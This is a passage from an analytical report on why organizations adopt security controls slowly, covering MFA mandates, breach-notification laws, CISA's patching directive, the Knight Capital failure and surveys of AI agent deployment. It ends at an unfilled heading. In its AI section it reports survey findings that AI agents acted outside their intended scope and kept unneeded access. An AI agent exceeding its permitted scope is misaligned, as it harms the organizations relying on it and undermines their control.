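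A mandate goes further than a default setting because customers cannot simply decline it. Among Datadog's customers in October 2023, about 21% of the Azure users who logged in did so without MFA. Microsoft began requiring MFA for Azure's administration websites in October 2024 and completed that phase in March 2025, according to Neowin's *Phase 2 of Azure mandatory MFA begins in October, Microsoft says* (2025). Microsoft's *Azure mandatory multifactor authentication phase 2 starting in October 2025* describes gradually extending the requirement to people who work with Azure resources in other ways. Microsoft took about ten years to go from offering MFA to organizations to requiring it for some of their most powerful accounts.

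GitHub applied its two-factor authentication mandate to existing users from the start. It announced in *Software security starts with the developer* that everyone who contributes code to the site would need a second factor by the end of 2023. The rollout began that March, and GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had complied. The number of active contributors with a second factor rose by 54%.

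GitHub's 95% is the share of people who complied with its two-factor rule, so it doesn't show how many accounts the rule protected from attackers. But it does show that a vendor can reach its existing users within about a year. If GitHub had only changed the default for new accounts, a developer who joined in 2012 might never have added a second factor.

### How attackers adapted

Attackers can respond to a common control by using routes it doesn't cover. Datadog's 2024 study found that intruders most often entered Microsoft 365 accounts by trying passwords stolen from other sites, but some used methods that get around MFA. In one, the victim logs in through a fake page that passes the password and code to the real site, and the attacker keeps the resulting session. In another, the victim approves a malicious app, as in the phone campaign against Salesforce customers. Datadog did not compare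 how common these methods were in earlier years, so its findings cannot show that wider use of MFA caused a shift.

IMDSv2 has a similar limit, since it does not stop malicious software already running on the server. Datadog's 2026 study describes Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through the free software packages developers build into their programs. Once inside, it collects credentials from several places, including the metadata service.

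Office macros, which are small programs inside documents, are an older example. Criminals had long used them to infect computers by email. Office used to show a warning with a button that turned the macro on, so an attacker only had to persuade the reader to click it. In 2022, Microsoft began to block macros by default in files from the internet and removed the button from the warning. The change came in a software update, so it reached existing copies of Office as well as new ones. Attackers then began to use other kinds of files more, such as disk images and shortcuts.

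Substitution of this kind makes a control less valuable, but it doesn't cancel the benefit measured for logins. Google and Microsoft counted compromised accounts, so the reductions they measured should already account for attackers who got around MFA, at least by the methods in use at the time. Those figures don't account for attacks that moved to other people's accounts or to different targets, such as the tokens stolen from Drift.

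### Why vendors wait

A safer default can break software that customers already use, and they will notice immediately. AWS warned that scripts that create public buckets would need changes. Microsoft announced its storage change in May 2023, six months before it took full effect, and let customers opt out. Even so, one customer replied that they didn't know whether the change would affect their websites. Microsoft paused its block on Office macros in July 2022 after complaints, then resumed it later that month.

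If a safer default breaks something, the vendor has to deal with the complaints and may lose customers, but most of the loss from a breach falls on others. Vendors therefore have much the same reason to delay safer defaults as a department has to deploy a system before its controls are ready.

Some of the feared problems turned out to be small. GitHub received fewer support requests about second factors after its mandate, which it credits largely to user research and better support. When Microsoft imposed stricter security on personal accounts, some users complained about having to register for MFA to play Xbox. But between 2014 and 2019, the share of people who could recover a lost password without help rose from less than 20% to more than 90%, and Microsoft kept over 10% more of its accounts. Both companies were reporting on their own programs, and a company has less reason to publicize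 a rollout that went badly.

Vendors still have good reasons to be careful about changing default settings. AWS cannot easily know whether an old program on a customer's server prints a weekly report or runs equipment in a hospital, and a change that interrupts the program could do more harm than the weakness it removes. But a vendor can often see which customers are unlikely to notice a change. Microsoft used such information in 2022, when it began turning on safer defaults with organizations that had no older login software.

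AWS had similar information about IMDSv2, because it counts requests to the old version. It could have enforced the new version on servers that had made no such requests for a year, after notifying their owners and giving them a chance to opt out. Some monthly or yearly jobs might still have failed. But customers can turn the old version back on without restarting the server, so they could have reversed most mistakes within minutes of finding the cause.

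## Did laws, audits and insurers close the gap?

Vendors delay safer defaults and their customers delay other controls, partly because someone else bears much of the loss from a failure. Governments and insurers can change this by making an organization pay for a failure or answer for a missing control before anything fails. Of the measures discussed here, a federal deadline for fixing certain software flaws has the strongest evidence of a large improvement. Laws that require companies to announce breaches seem to have had smaller effects.

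### Telling customers about a breach

In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell customers when an outsider may have obtained their personal data. Every other state later passed a similar law. Customers who receive a notice can protect themselves, for example by blocking new credit in their name. The laws are also meant to make companies improve their security before a breach happens. As Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) explain in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, companies are supposed to fear losing revenue from customers who stop buying after their data is exposed.

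*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with those in states that did not yet have one.

In an earlier draft, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the effect at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. They counted identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states in each half-year from 2002 to 2009, then adjusted for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

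The researchers could not tell which complaints resulted from breaches, so they measured the change in all reported identity theft. The published version's upper estimate is that breaches caused 35% of thefts. If so, a 5.7% fall in the total would require a 16% fall in thefts caused by breaches (5.7 / 0.35). That would be a large effect for a law that relies heavily on people reading a letter and acting on it. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring offered.

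The draft also gives reasons to doubt that the laws put much lasting pressure on companies. Their effect was statistically clear about a year after a law came into force, but not at six months or 18 months. Stricter laws, such as those that let customers sue, did not work measurably better. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 per record, and its quarterly profits were up 47% a year later.

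*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured one security control, how promptly companies updated their web server software. It covered 213,810 companies, using records from the Internet Archive, which saves old web pages along with details of the server software. It compared companies in California with those elsewhere, before and after California's breach disclosure law. Financial companies already had to disclose breaches under federal law, so they served as a check on the results.

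The law led California companies to use software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. In one of the study's estimates, the difference was 0.33 months, or about ten days, which was 1.7% of the software's age. The software was therefore about 19 months old with or without the law. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because companies based in other states also had to obey the law if they had customers in California.

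*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports more encouraging results. Companies had significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect, and were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Romanosky and colleagues had avoided counting breaches because companies disclose more of them once a law requires it. But more disclosure would make breaches appear to increase, so it cannot explain the decline. Companies might also look less carefully for breaches they would have to announce, which could explain part of the decline.

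### Deadlines for known flaws

In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing a catalog of software flaws that attackers were known to be using. Its Binding Operational Directive 22-01 required civilian federal agencies to fix each flaw in the catalog by a set date. Other organizations could use the catalog but were not required to.

Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, used internet scans of more than a million organizations to measure how quickly they fixed these flaws. The scans covered only internet-facing systems and could detect about 20% of the flaws in the catalog. Bitsight, which published the study, sells security ratings.

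Organizations took 174 days to fix half of their cataloged flaws, compared with 621 days for other flaws. The directive did not apply to most of these organizations, so the difference is weak evidence of the effect of a legal duty. The cataloged flaws were also more serious, with nearly 60% rated critical compared with 30% of the others. Organizations fixed cataloged critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as other critical flaws, but they fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or not they were cataloged.

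Comparing federal agencies with other organizations is more informative. Edwards found that agencies fixed 63% more of the cataloged flaws on time, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. The second row of the table uses CISA's own figures, as reported by SecurityWeek.

| Measure | Federal agencies | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline that were fixed on time | 53.6% | 34.2% (all other organizations) |
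| Change in cataloged flaws left exposed for 45 days or more | Down 72% | Down 31% (local governments and critical infrastructure) |

Edwards did not compare agencies with their own performance before the directive, so the agencies may always have been faster. CISA's figures address this problem because they measure change over time. If long exposures at federal agencies had fallen by 31%, as they did elsewhere, 69 of every 100 would have remained. Only 28 did, which is 59% fewer. CISA was assessing its own program, though, and federal agencies may have improved for other reasons too. The 31% fall elsewhere suggests that a public list of urgent flaws may help even without a legal duty to fix them.

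The directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. This may help explain why agencies still missed almost half of the one-week deadlines for critical flaws. Edwards offers another reason for delays in organizations generally, which is that security teams often find the flaws but depend on IT teams to install the updates, so the people who know about a problem may be unable to fix it.

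CISA replaced the directive in June 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the urgency of a repair now depends on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can fully automate its use, and how much control they would gain. CISA (2026) also requires agencies to identify every system they manage and confirm their exposed internet addresses every quarter. This should make coverage figures more reliable, since agencies cannot report flaws on systems they have lost track of. FedRAMP (2026), the government's authorization program for cloud services, is making related rules mandatory by December 7, 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect.

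### Sarbanes-Oxley and spreadsheets

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made senior executives personally responsible for certifying their companies' financial reports. Section 404 requires a public company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

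These controls include checks on any spreadsheet that feeds into the accounts. Suppose a finance employee uses one to estimate how many customers won't pay their bills, then copies the total into the accounting system. A wrong formula could misstate the company's profit even if the accounting system works correctly. The company could limit who can edit the spreadsheet, keep old versions and have a second person check the formulas.

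Section 404 gave companies a strong reason to find and control such spreadsheets, but there is little evidence of how far they did so. Six years after the act, *Enterprise Spreadsheet Management* still found businesses treating their spreadsheets as temporary. That finding covers business spreadsheets in general, so companies may have controlled the ones behind their accounts more carefully. Still, the finding suggests that a duty on senior executives doesn't automatically change the habits of the employee who built the spreadsheet.

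The act had a clearer effect on what outsiders can see. Public companies have to disclose material weaknesses in their financial controls, so investors and researchers can follow whether a company repairs them. Outsiders have no comparable record for most of the controls in the four waves.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. It requires them to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule began to apply in July 2011.

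About a year later, on August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error. Knight handled roughly 10% of trading in listed US stocks. Its automated router took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out how the failure developed:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
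2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a customer's order. Nobody tested whether the old function still worked.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.
4. On the morning of August 1, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them.
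5. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because its counter no longer worked.
6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. Power Peg then started on those servers too.

Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $6.65 billion in positions it had not meant to take.

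Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, which should have revealed the problem almost immediately. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop any orders, and the unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The router was making about 1,500 trades a second, far too fast for a control that relied on a person noticing a number and working out where it came from.

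Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm met the requirements. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after staff accidentally used test data in live trading. The firm fixed the causes of that error without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

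In March 2012, the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC found that the wording was an unintentional mistake and that the chief executive believed the controls were adequate. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. Knight's managers were therefore not knowingly pretending to have a control; they had checked the controls on their list, but the list omitted the one they needed most.

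In what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. It neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the company already had a far stronger financial reason to prevent the failure than any likely fine. Shifting losses onto others therefore cannot explain why it lacked an automatic stop. Its reviewers had not considered this kind of failure, and a bigger fine would have helped only if it had made them check more thoroughly.

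Knight's case cannot show that the rule failed in general. Other brokers may have installed automatic stops because of the rule, and the SEC doesn't issue orders about accidents that controls prevent.

### What insurers can require

Insurers have a reason to ask for better controls because they pay part of the loss from an attack. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began to ask applicants about multi-factor login, backups and tools that detect intruders. Some refused to cover companies without them. An insurer's conditions are harder to ignore than a warning because a company has to deal with them before its policy comes up for renewal.

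These conditions probably helped spread second login factors. But Microsoft and Google were turning on extra login steps by default during the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the increase insurers caused.

Insurers often rely on what applicants tell them. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had said it used a second factor for remote and administrative access but used one only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers apparently discovered the problem only after the attack. A "yes" on a form can also come from a company that protects every account or from one that protects only a few.

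Insurers also have less power to impose conditions when they are competing for customers. Cyber insurance prices rose steeply in 2021 and began to fall in 2023. When prices are falling, a company that dislikes one insurer's conditions can more easily find another insurer with looser ones.

Even an insurer that checks everything can correct only part of the incentive problem. In the earlier hypothetical example, the department's share of the expected loss was $60,000 a month. If insurance pays 80% of that share, the department's own expected loss falls to $12,000, and it has less reason to buy a control. The insurer can offset this by cutting the premium by up to $48,000 a month for departments that have the control. That brings the department's benefit back to only $60,000, which is still less than the control's $80,000 cost, even though the control would save everyone together $200,000.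 Insurance doesn't usually cover harm to outsiders for which the customer isn't liable, so it gives the insurer no reason to prevent that harm.

### Controls that exist only on paper

Outside pressure may lead organizations to buy a control without using it properly. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examined this kind of symbolic adoption in more than 5,000 US hospitals, which had 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. The researchers counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had adopted.

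Hospitals with more security technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach (e^0.34 ≈ 1.40). Hospitals with more valuable data may buy more tools, and better tools may uncover breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed, so this association doesn't show that the tools cause breaches.

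Angst and colleagues explain the result by dividing hospitals into "symbolic" and "substantive" adopters. The link between security tools and breaches grew worse over time for symbolic adopters but did not change significantly for substantive ones. Symbolic adopters were more likely to be small, old, for-profit and part of a small hospital system. By 2013, their estimated yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher than that of substantive adopters.

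The researchers did not observe whether staff used the tools. They used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time, then interpreted one group as symbolic adopters. Because the sorting was based on breach risk, it is unsurprising that this group had more breaches. The groups also differed in size, age and ownership in ways that fit the theory better than chance would suggest, but small, old hospitals might have more breaches because they have less money or fewer specialists.

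The symbolic group must also have been fairly small. Adding up the yearly differences between the groups gives about 1.2 extra breaches per symbolic hospital over the whole period. Since there were 938 breaches in total, the group could have included at most about 780 hospitals, or 13% of the sample, if the model is accurate. Even in the substantive group, hospitals with more tools did not have fewer breaches. Symbolic adoption may be a serious problem at some hospitals, but it does not explain this result.

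In *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson estimated both whether and how soon security failures happened at hospitals. The study covered 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to Johnson's plain-language account, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Security investments that hospitals made before a breach were associated with lower failure rates than those they made in response to one, and were more cost-effective. These early investments helped less when outside pressure prompted them than when hospitals made them voluntarily.

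This counts against mandates, but it doesn't show that hospitals would be safer without them. A hospital that invests voluntarily probably has managers who care about security and will make sure that staff use what they buy. Mandates are mainly for hospitals that might otherwise buy nothing. Another study by the same researchers supports this distinction, according to Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution*. Compliance with legal requirements improved protection among the worst hospitals, while organizations that regularly updated a security plan got much more from their spending.

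### Which features went with real change?

The three US rules with the most detailed evidence combined deadlines, measurement, named responsibility and penalties in different ways.

| Rule | Deadline | Outside measurement of the control | Named owner | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification laws | For sending notices | None | None for specific controls | Fines or lawsuits in some states | Server software about 2% newer in California |
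| Directive 22-01 | For each flaw | Progress reports and internet scans | The agency | None for lateness | Long exposures down 72%, compared with 31% elsewhere |
| Market access rule | For compliance and yearly reviews | No routine test of Knight's router | The chief executive | Fines | No automatic stop at Knight after a year |

The directive coincided with the largest measured improvement even though it had no penalty for lateness. A penalty is therefore not always necessary, although one might have reduced the number of missed deadlines. Some penalties also come only after a loss, as Capital One's $80 million fine and Knight's fine did.

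Naming an owner or setting a schedule was not enough to ensure that controls were in place at Knight and GSA. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate without knowing that the router had no automatic stop. GSA's policy required weekly log reviews, but nobody carried them out. In both cases, outsiders examined the control closely only after it had been missing for a year or more.

The evidence therefore best supports combining a specific task, a deadline and a check by someone outside the responsible team. The directive suited this approach unusually well because CISA added a flaw to the catalog only if a remedy was available, and a scan could often show whether an agency had applied it. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether a broker's controls are "reasonably designed". Researchers can also detect improvement more easily where a control is easy to measure, so the comparison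 may make rules like the directive look more effective than they are.

Some harder controls can still be tested directly. The SEC's rule relied on Knight to review its own controls and describe them accurately. An examiner could instead have asked Knight to exceed the $2 million limit in a test system and checked whether the orders stopped.

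## Does the deployment of AI agents follow the same pattern?

AI agents log in through the same kinds of cloud accounts, OAuth tokens and service accounts that organizations lost track of in earlier waves, so an agent can be affected by old control gaps as well as create new ones. The earlier causes all reappear, but the evidence for them is uneven. For example, unapproved chatbots are clearly common, but it is harder to establish whether unapproved agents are. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of managers, and companies that sell the missing controls funded many of those surveys.

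### How many organizations use agents?

Official statistics on AI rarely count agents separately. One exception is *AI Adoption Research* from DSIT, the British government's technology department, which surveyed 3,500 businesses by phone between February and May 2025. Sixteen percent used AI, and 7% of those used agents, which is about 1% of all businesses. That figure is now old. According to ONS, Britain's statistics office, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use any AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026.

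Estimates of AI adoption in the United States depend heavily on survey method. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey and reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises this to 32%, because large firms adopt AI more often. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Census figure with another survey from the same months, which gives an employment-weighted 78%, so weighting explains only part of the difference. ONS notes that surveys of senior executives tend to give higher figures, since executives take a broad view of the firm. A weakness of the Census survey is its low response rate, which the paper puts at only around 10%, though about 117,000 businesses responded.

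*The state of AI in 2026*, from the consulting firm McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* adds that the survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and that the share scaling agents did not exceed 12% in any single business function. An organization that is scaling agents may therefore be doing so in only one or two departments.

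Academic researchers have studied how teams run agents more than how many organizations use them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews, but only 111 respondents reported their system's deployment stage, and only 35 reported its number of users.

### Controls at breached organizations

IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organizations is the main evidence that controls over AI have become less common while problems have grown. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the study's results with those of the previous edition.

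| Control over AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval of AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| Governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

Five of the six controls became less common. The exception was adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Over the same period, the share of organizations with a security incident involving shadow AI (AI tools or agents that staff use without approval) rose from 20% to 43%. The share with an incident involving their own AI models or applications rose from 13% to 21%.

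The figures on AI policies are more mixed. The share of organizations with a finished policy fell from 37% to 32%, but the share with no policy at all also fell, from 41% to 35%. The share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%. Only 19% said their governance and security teams worked together on AI.

Each edition uses a new, non-random sample, so the organizations in the 2026 study may have had weaker programs from the start. Because that would lower the figures for several controls at once, the five declines are not five independent pieces of evidence. IBM also sells the kind of security products its findings favor.

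The number of organizations that answered each question also matters. If all of the roughly 600 organizations answered in both years, random sampling would produce a change as large as the one in approvals about one time in 70. But IBM's announcement of the 2025 edition gave the audit figure as a share of the organizations that already had an AI policy, or about 220. If the approval figures were also based on about 220 organizations in both years, random sampling would produce such a change about one time in seven.

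The increase in shadow AI incidents from 20% to 43% is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, though changes in the sample and better detection might each explain some of it. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, only 8% more than the overall average of $4.99 million.

### Where the surveys agree, and which questions were leading

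Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026. Only 21% said their organization had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected it to use agents at least moderately by 2027. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it compares current controls with expected future use. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as mature, and Deloitte sells advice on the subject.

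Four other surveys from 2026 asked more specific questions:

- The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports a survey that Token Security, which sells tools for managing non-human identities, commissioned.
- Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, describes a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm EMA for Cequence Security.
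- Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers and quotes an executive at the security company Illumio.
- SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* covers a survey of 750 managers by AvePoint, which sells data management software.

All four found that respondents were more positive about control in general than about specific parts of it.

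| Survey reported by | Confidence in general | A more specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 68% are highly confident they can see their agents | 82% found an unknown agent in the past year |
| Mascellino | 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents have no more access than they need | 32.7% give agents only the access they need |
| Zorz | 84% can see how AI reaches data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
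| SecurityBuzz | 82.7% are very or extremely confident of preventing unauthorized AI access to data | 72% of the "very" and 62% of the "extremely" confident had such an incident in the past year |

This agreement is more persuasive than any single percentage because the surveys had different sponsors and questions. It doesn't prove that the confident respondents were wrong, since an organization that has just found an unknown agent may be confident because its search worked. But in the first survey, at least half of the respondents must have both been highly confident and found an agent they didn't know about (68% + 82% − 100% = 50%).

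Some of the most striking figures come from questions that are easy to answer "yes" to. Zorz reports that 62% of respondents agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, but people tend to agree with statements put to them, and almost any safeguard could have been better. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne in which 87% of 3,600 managers wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, though few managers would say that theirs could not be improved.

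The figures on agents acting without approval need similar care. Seventy percent of the respondents in Zorz's article said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. A company could truthfully say this after automating one trivial decision. In the Vanson Bourne survey, more than half of the managers said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without approval. That share ranged only from 54% to 59% across five very different kinds of AI, including robotic process automation (RPA), which suggests that many respondents did not distinguish carefully between them.

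Estimates of harm depend heavily on the definition. EMA found that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organizations. Of all respondents, 29% reported a measurable impact and 35.6% had caught a near-miss before any material harm. Those two groups add up to about 65%, so more than half of the organizations whose agents exceeded their scope had apparently stopped the problem in time. AvePoint, which used a broad list of events, found an agent-related security incident at 88.4% of organizations. IBM found incidents involving AI models and applications at only 21%, although every organization in its study had suffered a breach.

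### Use without approval

The clearest evidence of unapproved use comes from interviews. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 leaders from 27 Australian organizations in communications, energy and water between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants at 26 of the 27 described unapproved use, or "shadow AI", mostly for drafting, summarizing and research. Some estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used it. The remaining organization had blocked unapproved tools on company computers early and reported no use, although staff could still have used them on their own phones without its knowledge.

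Staff used unapproved AI tools for much the same reasons as shadow IT. They wanted to save time, consumer tools were easy to get, and approved ones arrived late. At some organizations, staff were using ChatGPT before the policies appeared, and unapproved use continued after the employer supplied an alternative. A Canadian healthcare manager in the Vanson Bourne survey admitted to uploading company information to an AI app and added, "I understand the security implications." The Dutch employees who used unapproved software despite knowing the dangers described a similar choice.

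Official statistics also suggest that some workers use AI without their employer's approval. ONS found that 55% of workers in Britain used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. The first figure includes self-employed people and use for study, so the difference overstates unapproved use. In the US Census Bureau's survey, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

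Participants in the Australian interviews reported no unapproved agents, only people chatting with AI tools. This seems to contradict the Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 82% of organizations had discovered unknown agents. The two findings may cover different things, because the alliance's respondents most often found these agents in their internal automation systems and on AI platforms, where an employee might build one with a tool the company already provides. A manager might not call that shadow AI. The Australian organizations are also strictly regulated, and their leaders could only describe agents they knew about. In AvePoint's survey, 21% of respondents couldn't tell whether staff were building agents with unapproved tools.

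Evidence of unapproved AI use is strong, but evidence of unapproved agents comes mainly from surveys by companies that sell products for finding them.

### Protections left optional

Organizations have often deployed AI without using the access controls available to them. In IBM's study, only 40% of organizations applied access controls to AI models and data. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls.

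The 92% needs to be compared with the share of organizations that lacked such controls but had no AI-related breach. If 60% of all the organizations lacked the controls and 21% had a breach, then about 51% of those without a breach lacked them too ((60 − 0.21 × 92) / 79 ≈ 51%). The difference is still large and is consistent with access controls preventing some breaches. But the two questions may have used different definitions, and someone whose AI system has just been attacked is more likely to decide that its controls were not "proper".

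Suppliers can also add a risk without the customer doing anything. Several of the Australian participants complained that vendors had switched on AI features in software their organizations had already approved. Others described references to AI hidden in small print or models that changed without notice. Customers have to notice these AI features and turn them off, whereas a private cloud storage bucket usually became public only when someone at the customer opened it.

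Many organizations do use the options to limit what their agents can do, at least on paper. At least one in the Australian study had disabled a product's agent functions but left the rest available. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but required human review of riskier ones, and only 13% ran fully autonomous agents. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites another survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene.

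### Rules written but not enforced

EMA asked whether organizations required each agent to have its own identity, so that records show which agent did what. It found that 54.5% of respondents required this and enforced it, while 32.2% required it but enforced it inconsistently. More than a third of the organizations with the rule (32.2 / 86.7) thus had a gap that Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, described as "between what's written down and what's enforced". GSA's weekly log review was an extreme case of the same problem, since nobody carried it out for any bot.

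Unclear responsibility probably contributes. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff by Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary that sells monitoring software. Thirty-eight percent said their organization had not clearly decided who was responsible for monitoring AI, and 42% said their main difficulty was that another team was in charge of it. GSA's bot managers and system owners similarly disagreed over security plans.

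Many organizations have not yet written any rules for AI. The best evidence comes from *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026) by Tilastokeskus, Finland's statistics office, though it covers AI in general rather than agents specifically.

| Finnish firms | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 38% | 55% |
| Have written guidelines or practices for AI | 15% | 27% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23 | 28 |

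The share of firms with written rules rose quickly, but the share using AI rose by more, so the gap between them widened from 23 to 28 percentage points. But the number of firms with rules for every 100 that used AI still rose, from 39 in 2025 to 49 in 2026. Firms that adopted AI earlier may be writing rules while new adopters start without them, which would fit both results. Written rules were much more common in larger firms, at 68% of those with at least 100 employees compared with 16% of those with 10 to 19. The survey did not cover whether anyone followed the rules.

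### Leftover access

AI agents seem likely to leave behind accounts that outlast their purpose, as earlier automation did. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 59% of organizations clearly documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed the agents' permissions. But only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. GSA likewise started building bots without a plan for shutting them down.

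EMA found that organizations had ended or indefinitely paused 30% of their agent pilots, and that many of those pilots still had the credentials and live-system access they had been given. The theft at Klue began with a credential left over from an integration that the company had tested and abandoned. In IBM's study, only 46% of organizations secured the non-human identities in their AI workflows.

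No study has scanned organizations' systems to count the credentials their agents left behind. The closest figures are Datadog's counts of old access keys, which cover all kinds of software. The case therefore rests on managers' own accounts of their procedures. They have little reason to exaggerate the problem, since a manager who wants to look competent would claim to have a process for retiring agents.

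### Rewards for deploying fast

Companies feel pressure to adopt AI, partly because they overestimate how many others use it. In DSIT's interviews, businesses said they had to use AI to stay competitive, and one large company called it "imperative to survival". Those that used AI believed that most other businesses did too, but the share was 16% in the department's own survey.

Organizations are reluctant to restrict an agent once it is useful. Nandakumara, the Illumio executive whom Zorz quotes, says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so organizations put off limiting it until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools for restricting access, but the account matches how temporary spreadsheets and old access keys became permanent.

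Other evidence shows organizations slowing down. In AvePoint's survey, 86% had delayed agent projects because of concerns about data security and management. EMA found that security was a major factor in 48.5% of stalled pilots. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of managers ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

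These answers suggest that companies don't simply rush ahead, though managers may have chosen the priority that sounds more responsible. Companies that delayed deployment may also have resumed it before the missing control was ready. Despite the delays, AvePoint's respondents estimated that the share of work processes involving agents had risen from 27% to 39% in a year. The incentives described earlier favor early deployment but don't make it inevitable.

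### Three failures

A few incidents show what happens when an agent has more access than its task requires.

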